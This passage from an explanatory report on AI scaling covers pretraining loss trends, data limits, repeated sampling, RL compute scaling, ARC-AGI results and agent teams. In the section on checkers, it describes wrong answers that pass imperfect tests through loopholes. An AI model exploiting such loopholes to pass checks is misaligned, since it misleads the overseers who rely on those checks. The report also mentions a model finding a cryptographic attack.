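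Mowshowitz mentions another possible distortion. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when it released GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for the change. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 5% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the average loss rises by about 5% even if the model is just as good. A loss of 0.87 would become 0.92, hiding an improvement about half as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Part of the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could therefore be due to the new tokenizer. A change made in 2024 could not directly explain a steep fall in 2026, but correcting for it would reduce the contrast between the two periods.

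Anthropic's losses provide a partial check, because Anthropic used different test data. 机器之心 reports that these losses fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By November, Anthropic's best unreleased model had reached 0.225. The loss fell by 0.029 in the 14 months to April, then by another 0.025 in the next seven. Released models sped up little, if at all; the best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237. Techkoll reports that METR also sees Anthropic's losses falling faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling beforehand.

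This difference between the companies fits an explanation from a LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problems around March 2026 and produced a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all these improvements together, and it had accumulated many more chips than it had been able to use for pretraining. By gw's estimate, five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for one or two further increases in scale, possibly overlapping.

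gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. It has the advantage of relying mostly on ordinary events that people already knew about. It also explains why OpenAI's curve bends more sharply than Anthropic's, since only OpenAI had two missing years to make up. It does not explain why Anthropic's loss might be falling faster as well.

Better methods, which here include better data, are part of gw's account too, since he credits two years of human research as well as larger runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training settings. They used at most 10^19 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of a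 large commercial run, and judged the models by benchmark scores instead of loss, so the figures may not carry over to frontier models.

Anthropic has released one piece of direct evidence about the size of its training runs. McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author in 2020 and now Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases much less. That is under a fifth of what xAI used to train Grok 4, so Anthropic did not catch up with its competitors simply by making its training runs bigger than theirs. But its own runs could have grown several-fold from one generation to the next without passing 10^26, so scale may still have contributed substantially.

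AI systems may also have sped up the research, as METR concluded they had at Anthropic. Pachocki expects them to do much more, and thinks they could conceivably bring a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics. The 2026 figures may already include some of AI's contribution, but it can't be separated from people's, because an improvement to a training recipe has the same effect on loss whether a person or a machine thought of it.

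OpenAI's chart shows only loss and dates, so it cannot separate these causes. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs. Determining whether humans or AI made the discoveries behind the rest would require OpenAI's internal records of who proposed and tested each change.

Later results should help distinguish gw's explanation from AI-driven progress. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon return to a slower decline, because a backlog of ideas and unused chips eventually runs out. If AI systems are doing more and more of the research, the loss could keep falling quickly or even accelerate its decline. The nine months between METR's breakpoint and OpenAI's publication are too short a period to tell.

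## What computation buys when training data is fixed

A developer who uses ten times as much compute needs about three times as much text to keep model size and data in balance, but the supply of text grows far more slowly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year. Several groups have therefore studied what a developer could do with plenty of compute but no new text.

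### Why data sets a floor

Enlarging the model shrinks only the loss formula's term for limited model size and leaves the term for limited data, B/D^b, unchanged. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier table uses about a trillion parameters and 16.4 trillion tokens. With Epoch AI's constants, its reducible loss is 0.063, of which 0.032 comes from the model's limited size and 0.031 from the limited data.

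A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, would have a reducible loss of 0.045. One a hundred times larger would reach 0.037, and no model trained on that text could get below 0.031, however large. A developer with seven times as much text would reach 0.031 with only 56 times the original compute.

This calculation assumes that the model sees each token once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) points out that the formula does not distinguish between the number of examples a model has seen and the number of different examples available. A developer who runs out of text can train on it again, but the formula does not predict how much that helps.

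### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly repeated text loses its value for training. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same data. In one comparison, a model that read 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once.

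They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that came out at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes over the text | Worth, in multiples of the original text |
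|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 15.8 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula overestimates the benefit of making very many passes over the same data, because it leaves out overfitting. After too many passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. They saw this happen, for example in models trained for 44 passes.

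In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for overfitting that grows with the number of repeats and with the model's size relative to the text. They found that each extra pass does more damage than the one before. To compare their formula with the 2023 one, they trained the model each recommended given 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The 2023 formula called for 950 million parameters and seven passes, and theirs for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Their model had a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the other, so it gave the correct next token about 9% more probability on average.

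How well repetition works also depends on the kind of training. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words throughout a passage, gain more from repeated text than models that predict the next word. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that in fine-tuning, the further training after pretraining, several passes over a small set of worked reasoning examples can beat one pass over a larger set.

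### Unlimited compute and 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. They began with the standard approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model, but adding compute this way soon stopped helping and eventually hurt performance. Even with the number of passes through the text tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

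One of their two changes was to increase weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. The best setting for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43.

The other change was to train a group of models, called an ensemble, on the same text and average their predictions. Each model started from different random parameters and was trained on the text in a different order. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the fitted curve predicted for a single model of unlimited size. One explanation is that each model happens to learn different patterns in the text.

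The table shows each recipe's results. The third column estimates how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to match them, and the last column gives this multiple for the best models that Kim and colleagues actually trained.

| Recipe | Lowest loss | Data efficiency at the limit | Data efficiency achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, larger models | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
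| Strong weight decay, larger models and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The limits for the second and third recipes are extrapolations, and the third recipe's limit comes from curves fitted to the end points of other curves. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found about the same gains, which suggests that the method makes any amount of text as useful as roughly five times as much. A constant gain of this kind reduces the lowest loss a model can reach with a fixed amount of text, but more compute still can't bring the loss below that new limit.

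### A contest with no limit on compute

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* is an open contest, begun in February 2026, to reach the lowest loss by training on 100 million tokens of web text. The main track has almost no limit on compute, with a practical ceiling of 64 H100 chips for a week. That is about 100,000 times the compute needed to train a basic model on the text once.

The starting entry took 47 minutes on eight H100s and had a loss of 3.402. A day later, an ensemble of eight such models reached 3.264. By 23 April the record was 3.001, set by an ensemble that took 68 hours on 32 chips, about 350 times the original compute.

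A parallel track limits entrants to one hour on eight chips, so nearly all the progress there comes from better methods. Its record fell from 3.402 to 3.195 over the same two months. About half of the improvement on the unlimited track could therefore have been achieved without much extra compute. The other half required both more compute and ideas for using it, such as training each new model partly to imitate the previous one.

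In March, Q Labs reported that its ensemble did as well with 100 million tokens as a standard model would with a billion. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised this tenfold gain to 12.9-fold in *q0*. Instead of training every member of the ensemble from scratch, they saved many versions of a few models during training. Each version learned partly from its predecessor, and a final step determined how much weight to give each one. Their baseline was a simpler recipe than the one Kim and colleagues used, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Kim's.

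This method matched a conventional ensemble with less than a quarter as many passes over the text, but it too ran into diminishing returns. Going from 256 passes to 960 lowered the loss only from 3.003 to 2.987. An ensemble also takes more computation to use, because every member has to process every request. Developers can avoid most of this extra computation by training a single model to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues kept 83% of the benefit in a model one eighth the size.

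*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) presents a mathematical theory of ensembles trained on repeated data. As in these experiments, extra compute brings the loss steadily closer to a limit above zero. Leading models use more than 100,000 times as much text, and nobody has published a test of these methods at that scale. Q Labs calls it an open question whether the winning techniques will carry over.

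### How much text a person needs

These experiments use about as much language as a person encounters while growing up. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by age 20, or roughly 290 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as many. The daily figure is a guess, but even if it were tripled, Llama's training data would still contain more than 10,000 times as many tokens.

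The best models trained on this little text are far less capable than a 20-year-old. After 960 passes, the ensemble that Mandal and colleagues built scored 49% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would score about 25%. If Llama achieved the same 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency, it would still need about 4,000 times as much data as a person.

The comparison is unfair to machines in some ways. Llama learned far more facts than any person knows, and a child also learns from seeing, touching and trying things out. But people who have been blind from birth learn to reason well, so visual data can't fully explain the difference. People may also inherit useful expectations from evolution, as Cotra suggested. In that case, a machine might need a lot of data once to acquire similar expectations, and much less for each new task.

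### Turning computation into data

Developers can also use compute to generate new training data. This works best when something other than the model determines what is correct. AlphaZero's games and AlphaGeometry's proofs made good training data because fixed rules settled who had won and which steps were valid. In programming and mathematics, developers can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep only the attempts that pass the tests or the proof checker.

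Ordinary text has no such check. A model that writes an essay about the causes of a war may repeat its own mistakes, and a second model trained on the essay will learn them. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that models get steadily worse when each generation is trained on the output of earlier ones.

Yet Kim and colleagues found that text generated by a model could help train a better one. They trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model clearly outperformed the first and roughly matched the fitted limit for a single model of unlimited size. They credit the real text in the mixture with preventing the decline that others had observed.

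A student model could learn more than its teacher knew from the same 200 million tokens because the teacher had not extracted everything in them. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that the student in effect combines what the teacher learned with what it learns for itself, much like an ensemble of two models. Mandal and colleagues trained their models on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which also indicate which wrong words were nearly right.

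Generated text can therefore help a model make better use of what people have already written, but it can't supply facts that the original text neither contains nor implies. For example, rewriting medical papers can't show whether an untested drug works, which requires a trial or a simulation accurate enough to replace one.

### How long human text will last

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that training sets would match the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. In 2024, Epoch AI, where several of them worked, estimated that stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

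According to the loss formula, 300 trillion tokens would be the optimal amount of training data for a run of about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 80 times the size of Grok 4's. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the largest runs would reach that size around the end of 2028. Because the amount of text needed nearly doubles every year, training on the same text four times would postpone the shortage by about two years, and a fivefold gain in data efficiency would postpone it by about two and a half.

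The shortage may come sooner, because developers often cut running costs by training smaller models on more text than the formula recommends. Patel and Han say that leading models use up to 100 times the recommended ratio of text to parameters. At that ratio, a training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 360 trillion tokens, which is more than the estimated stock, so a developer would already have to repeat text or generate it.

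*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English as areas where training data is acutely scarce. Compute can do a lot to make up for the shortage in code and mathematics, where machines can check the results, but much less in medicine or a language with few writers.

Villalobos and colleagues thought progress could continue after new text runs out, with help from synthetic data, better data efficiency and learning from fields with plenty of data. Muennighoff and colleagues found some evidence for the last of these. In their experiments, adding Python code to English text could help as much as doubling the text, even on tests that involved no programming.

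OpenAI's loss also fell unusually fast in 2026, the first year in which the forecast allowed for a shortage, so a lack of text evidently wasn't holding back its pretraining. Leading developers don't publish how much of their data is synthetic, so it is hard to know how they have avoided a shortage. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They warn that the main source of progress in pretraining will stall if the benefits of synthetic data turn out to be limited, though they see no particular reason to expect this. Even if it happened, models could improve through training after pretraining, as OpenAI's did before 2026.

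## What computation buys through trial and error and longer thinking

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it calculates. Someone with spare chips can therefore ask it a hard question many times. A developer can also train the model on its own successful attempts, or let it reason for longer before answering. These methods need no new text, but they work far better when a machine can check the answers.

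### Asking the same question many times

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 1% of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. An even chance takes roughly 0.7/p attempts, so a problem that the model solves once in a million tries needs about 700,000. Blind search would need vastly more, because it doesn't favor plausible answers as a trained model does.

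In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test of repeated sampling. They gave models up to 10,000 attempts at math and programming problems, and up to 250 attempts at fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Lite). They counted the problems a model solved at least once, a measure they call coverage.

| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts |
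|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, real software faults | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Eight Pythia models, competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

DeepSeek's 56% beat the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system of the time. Five DeepSeek attempts at every fault cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6% of the faults, while one attempt at each by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%.

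Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. The formula explains why this can happen, since ten times as many attempts bring problems with a tenth of the success rate within reach, and the problems in a typical test vary widely in difficulty. Steady gains in coverage therefore require exponentially growing computation.

The Pythia models never solved a programming problem, probably because they had seen too little code in training. Ten thousand failures make a success rate above about 0.03% on any given problem unlikely, but they don't prove that p is zero. If p is zero, the formula gives zero for every k.

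An average success rate can hide problems that a model will never solve. If a model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set, and completely misunderstands the other half, its average success rate is 1%. If every problem had that 1% chance, a hundred attempts at each would solve 63% of them. This model would solve only 43%, and no number of attempts would solve more than half.

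### When nothing can recognise the right answer

Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct, by comparing every attempt with the known answer. A user with a new problem can't do this, so the researchers also tested three ways of choosing among the attempts: a majority vote, a second model that scored each solution, and a combination of the two. With Llama-3-8B on the mathematics problems, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems that the best selection method got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

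Majority voting fails here because the most common answer can be wrong. If a model gets a problem right 1% of the time and makes the same mistake 30% of the time, the mistake will win the vote, and adding more votes makes this more certain.

Some of the coverage was also luck, at least for the weakest models. Only the final answer was graded, and in school mathematics that is often a small whole number, so a model that guesses 10,000 times will sometimes get it right by chance. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's correct solutions to easier problems and found that the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, but they did not report a similar check for Pythia.

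Automatic checkers make mistakes too. For 11.3% of the software faults, the tests could give different results for the same solution. In the programming contest, the tests rejected some correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues examined.

More attempts cannot make up for a checker that accepts wrong answers. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being right and a 0.4% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. The first answer to pass will be right only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, of the time, whether it takes ten attempts or ten thousand. Harder problems lower that share, since right answers become rarer while loopholes in the tests may stay just as easy to find.

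### Training on the attempts that worked

Repeated sampling doesn't change the model, so the next user has to run all the attempts again. Reinforcement learning uses successful attempts to raise p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If training raises p from 1% to 10%, one attempt by the new model is about as likely to succeed as ten by the old one.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring how the gains grow with computation. They trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested them on another 1,000. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

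R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of computation, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

For their best recipe, B was about 2. At that steepness, a third of C_mid gives 10% of the possible gain, three times C_mid gives 90%, and ten times C_mid gives 99%. Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and the second half closely followed the forecast.

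The ceiling depended on the recipe. In one comparison, using more precise numbers for the calculations in the network's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. No amount of computation would have taken the original version that far. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised the ceiling, although it slowed early progress. Some recipes that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a company that judged them by small experiments could use its chips on the wrong one.

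A better starting model helped most. Llama 4 Scout, which is much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model used in most of the experiments, outperformed the smaller model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

These ceilings apply to one model and one set of problems. Extra computation meant going over the same problems again, much like rereading the same text in pretraining, and new problems might have raised the limit. Most developers may also stop training well before they reach the limit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, and that over the usual range a simpler rule fits just as well, with each tenfold increase in computation adding a fixed number of points. Forecasts from these curves were highly reliable up to twice the computation in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. Developers have increased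 this kind of training tenfold from one model to the next, a much larger step than the doubling in those forecasts.

### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons at length can build on its own partial success, which separate attempts cannot do. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. A complete attempt then succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average. If the model can check each step and retry the ones it gets wrong, it needs about 20 steps in total. Natural selection gained an advantage over blind search in a similar way, by keeping what already worked. This depends on noticing mistakes, so longer reasoning also needs a kind of checker, in this case inside the model.

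Reinforcement learning taught models to use long reasoning well, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from the training and how much from the longer reasoning. In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to separate the two using charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

On a mathematics competition called AIME, a hundred times as much thinking raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved the score roughly half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking, so matching the gain from a hundred times as much thinking would take about 10,000 times as much training computation. In general, multiplying the training by some number raises the score about as much as multiplying the thinking by the square root of that number.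 Ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore has about the same effect as three times as much thinking.

Later models roughly fitted this rule. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's scores.

A threefold saving on every answer can still be well worthwhile if reinforcement learning is a small part of the cost of training. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. But xAI's charts suggested that Grok 4 had already used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He concluded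 that developers might no longer be able to use more computation to make models more intelligent, only to let them think longer.

His rule has held up better than this conclusion, since the later work on reinforcement learning also found that gains grow with the logarithm of computation. But Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, and in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again. Khatri's result with Llama 4 Scout suggests that a better pretrained model gains more from the same reinforcement learning, so progress in pretraining can reduce the computation that reinforcement learning needs for a given gain. Ord's figures also came from a few charts, one of which had no numbers on its horizontal axis. They describe OpenAI's methods of 2024 and 2025, and other methods may gain more or less from the same increase in computation.

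### The ARC puzzles, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have used nearly all of these methods on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet designed to test how well a system copes with something new. A puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

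In 2020 the leading approach was program search. A programmer wrote a list of basic operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an area with colour, and the computer tried combinations until one reproduced all the examples. With 100 operations, there are 100 million possible sequences of four operations but 10^20 sequences of ten, so the method fails on complicated rules. Even so, Chollet estimates in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that basic enumeration could solve up to half the puzzles. GPT-3 solved none of them, and GPT-4o, after four more years of scaling, solved 5%.

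In 2024, people combined the two approaches by having a language model propose the programs. The table gives results from ARC Prize and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* on the same kind of private test.

| System | Date | Score | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt: a language model writes thousands of programs per puzzle | June 2024 | 43.0% | $40,000 |
| Jeremy Berman: a language model writes programs, and the best ones are revised | December 2024 | 53.6% | $2,900 |
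| OpenAI's o3, 6 samples per puzzle | December 2024 | 75.7% | $2,680 |
| OpenAI's o3, 1,024 samples per puzzle | December 2024 | 87.5% | $456,000 |

Between the last two rows, about 170 times as much computation cut the share of unsolved puzzles from 24.3% to 12.5%. Using a better system improved the score more without costing more, as o3 with six samples scored 22 points higher than Berman's system and cost slightly less. With 1,024 samples, o3 cost $4,560 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person, and on a separate public set it still failed on 9% of puzzles that people find straightforward.

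Chollet concluded, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He is probably right, since GPT-4o had barely improved on its predecessors. But o3 needed computation as well as new ideas to reach 87.5%. OpenAI had found a way to train models to reason, which let them use computation that GPT-4 could not have used. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize could not tell how much that had helped.

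Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with high compute. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize. Small systems have also improved greatly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the annual contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Contest entries run under strict limits on computation, so most of that gain presumably came from better methods and open models.

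ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. Leading models scored below 1% in May (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*), and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the test in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while a second set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

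| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Higher effort usually raised the score in the standard set-up, yet the maximum setting cost the least, probably because thinking harder about each move saved Astra many pointless moves. Preserving the reasoning made a bigger difference than adding more of it. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with preserved reasoning on the games it solved in both set-ups.

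The set-up also makes the models' improvement look more sudden than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people were comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI also reported that Sol beat Opus 5's 30.2% when its reasoning was preserved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol therefore already had some of the ability in July, but the standard set-up hid it by discarding the model's reasoning after every move.

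For a given model, though, longer thinking still brings diminishing returns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. The big jumps in scores came with new models and new ways of using them.

### Discoveries that a machine can check

Some of the most impressive results of 2026 came on problems that experts had failed to solve but whose solutions others could test. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 worth of computation. HAWK's designers withdrew the method the next day.

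The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For example, an attacker would need about 2^128 steps to break a key with a strength of 128 bits. At one operation per step, this would have taken all the AI chips running in March 2026 about 260 million years. If the key's strength were halved to 64 bits, the same chips could do the required 2^64 steps in less than a thousandth of a second. These are round numbers and not HAWK's own, but they show why spending $100,000 on looking for a weakness can achieve more than using all those chips to guess keys.

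In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A version posted five days later needed only 76,000 lines. A checker like this removes the problem that made majority voting fail. People can trust the proof without reading it, as long as they have checked that the theorem it proves is the right one.

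People took part in both discoveries. One researcher worked with the model on HAWK, and Alpöge chose and guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is therefore unclear what the models would have done with the same computation and no guidance. The choice of model also mattered, because a weaker one may have had so little chance of finding either result that a hundred times the computation would not have helped.

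### What the next dollar buys

Companies and researchers are more likely to publish discoveries than failed attempts. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the "expenditure horizon", which takes the failures into account. People and AI agents work on the same problem, and METR plots how much each improves the result for a given amount of money. Agents usually make faster progress at first and then slow down. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up.

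METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. Experienced contestants needed about 16 hours of work, which METR valued at roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR then gave several AI agents the record from March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let them spend more than $10,000 trying to beat it. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but at METR's price for human work, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to an improvement of little more than 1%.

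Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice won't necessarily double the gain. METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They pick those apples quickly and cheaply, but sending them back to the same tree brings in little more. A person picks more slowly but can reach the higher branches. This is the p = 0 problem again, applied to improvements instead of answers.

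METR's figures are rough. It had little information about what human work on the contest costs, and it thought its agents ran experiments wastefully. Higher or lower costs for the agents would not have changed the result much, though, because their progress had flattened out. Stronger models have appeared since, and they can probably get further.

### Teams of agents

A company with a million chips can run many agents at once, and some people expect such teams to achieve what no single agent could. James Evans and colleagues argued this in an essay in *Science*. According to the blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), they reason that people together can solve problems that no individual can, so societies of AI agents may do the same. The blogger admires Evans's work but doubts the conclusion, and complains that leading journals like to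 promote the AI industry's story.

Human groups benefit from having members who know different things and make different mistakes. Copies of one model share their training, so they tend to be wrong together. Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters when a group averages its estimates. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of r, then n members are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

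independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten, and with 0.5 they are worth two. Adding agents can never take the figure above 1/r.

Teams can also divide the work instead of voting on it, and then shared mistakes matter less. A thousand agents can examine a thousand files, or try a thousand different approaches to a proof. But if a tenth of a job has to be done one step after another, even an unlimited team can finish it only ten times as fast as one agent. Giving agents different roles, tools or underlying models may also make their errors less correlated.

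The systems that ARC Prize lists for the public games of ARC-AGI-3 offer some evidence, though their developers reported most of the scores themselves. DreamTeam, in which six agents with fixed roles share a workspace, scored 38.1% in May 2026 and cost $18,000. In July, a single coding agent called baseline1 scored 99.0% for $400. It wrote a small program that imitated each game, checked the program against what it had seen, and used it to plan. Another system, Tycho, scored 100% for $2,986. Its main model could delegate building such a program to a helper.

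This doesn't prove that teams are a waste of money. When DreamTeam came out, leading models on their own scored below 1% on ARC Prize's private games, and the underlying models could have improved a lot in the next two months. But baseline1 also had a way to detect when it had misunderstood the game, which more team members would not have provided.

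## How much progress comes from computation and how much from better methods

Estimates vary widely on how much of AI's improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods, partly because the two contributions overlap. Some methods help far more in large training runs than in small ones, and finding methods takes experiments, which also need compute. AI systems have also begun to help with the research, which gives companies another way to use compute to find better methods.

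### Measuring better methods

"Algorithmic progress" means any improvement in methods or data that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. If last year's training recipe needed 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and this year's needs 2.5 × 10^23, the year's progress was fourfold. Researchers can measure this most directly by training models with both recipes, but that is expensive, so they often estimate it from others' published results.

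Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a conference paper from 2024. They used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 whose size, training data and loss on standard test texts they could find. They took DeepMind's loss formula and added the date of publication:

L = E + (A/N^a) × e^(−gt) + (B/D^b) × e^(−ht).

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods shrink the two kinds of reducible loss. If g is positive, a model published later can do as well as a larger model published earlier. From these rates, Ho and colleagues calculated how quickly each parameter and each token of training data became more effective. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. For example, if parameters and tokens each became twice as effective every 16 months, the compute needed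 for a given loss would halve every eight months.

Eight months was their central estimate, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Halving every eight months means methods improve 2.8-fold a year, close to the factor of 3 used earlier to calculate effective compute. The ends of the interval imply 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year, so that factor lies within a very wide range.

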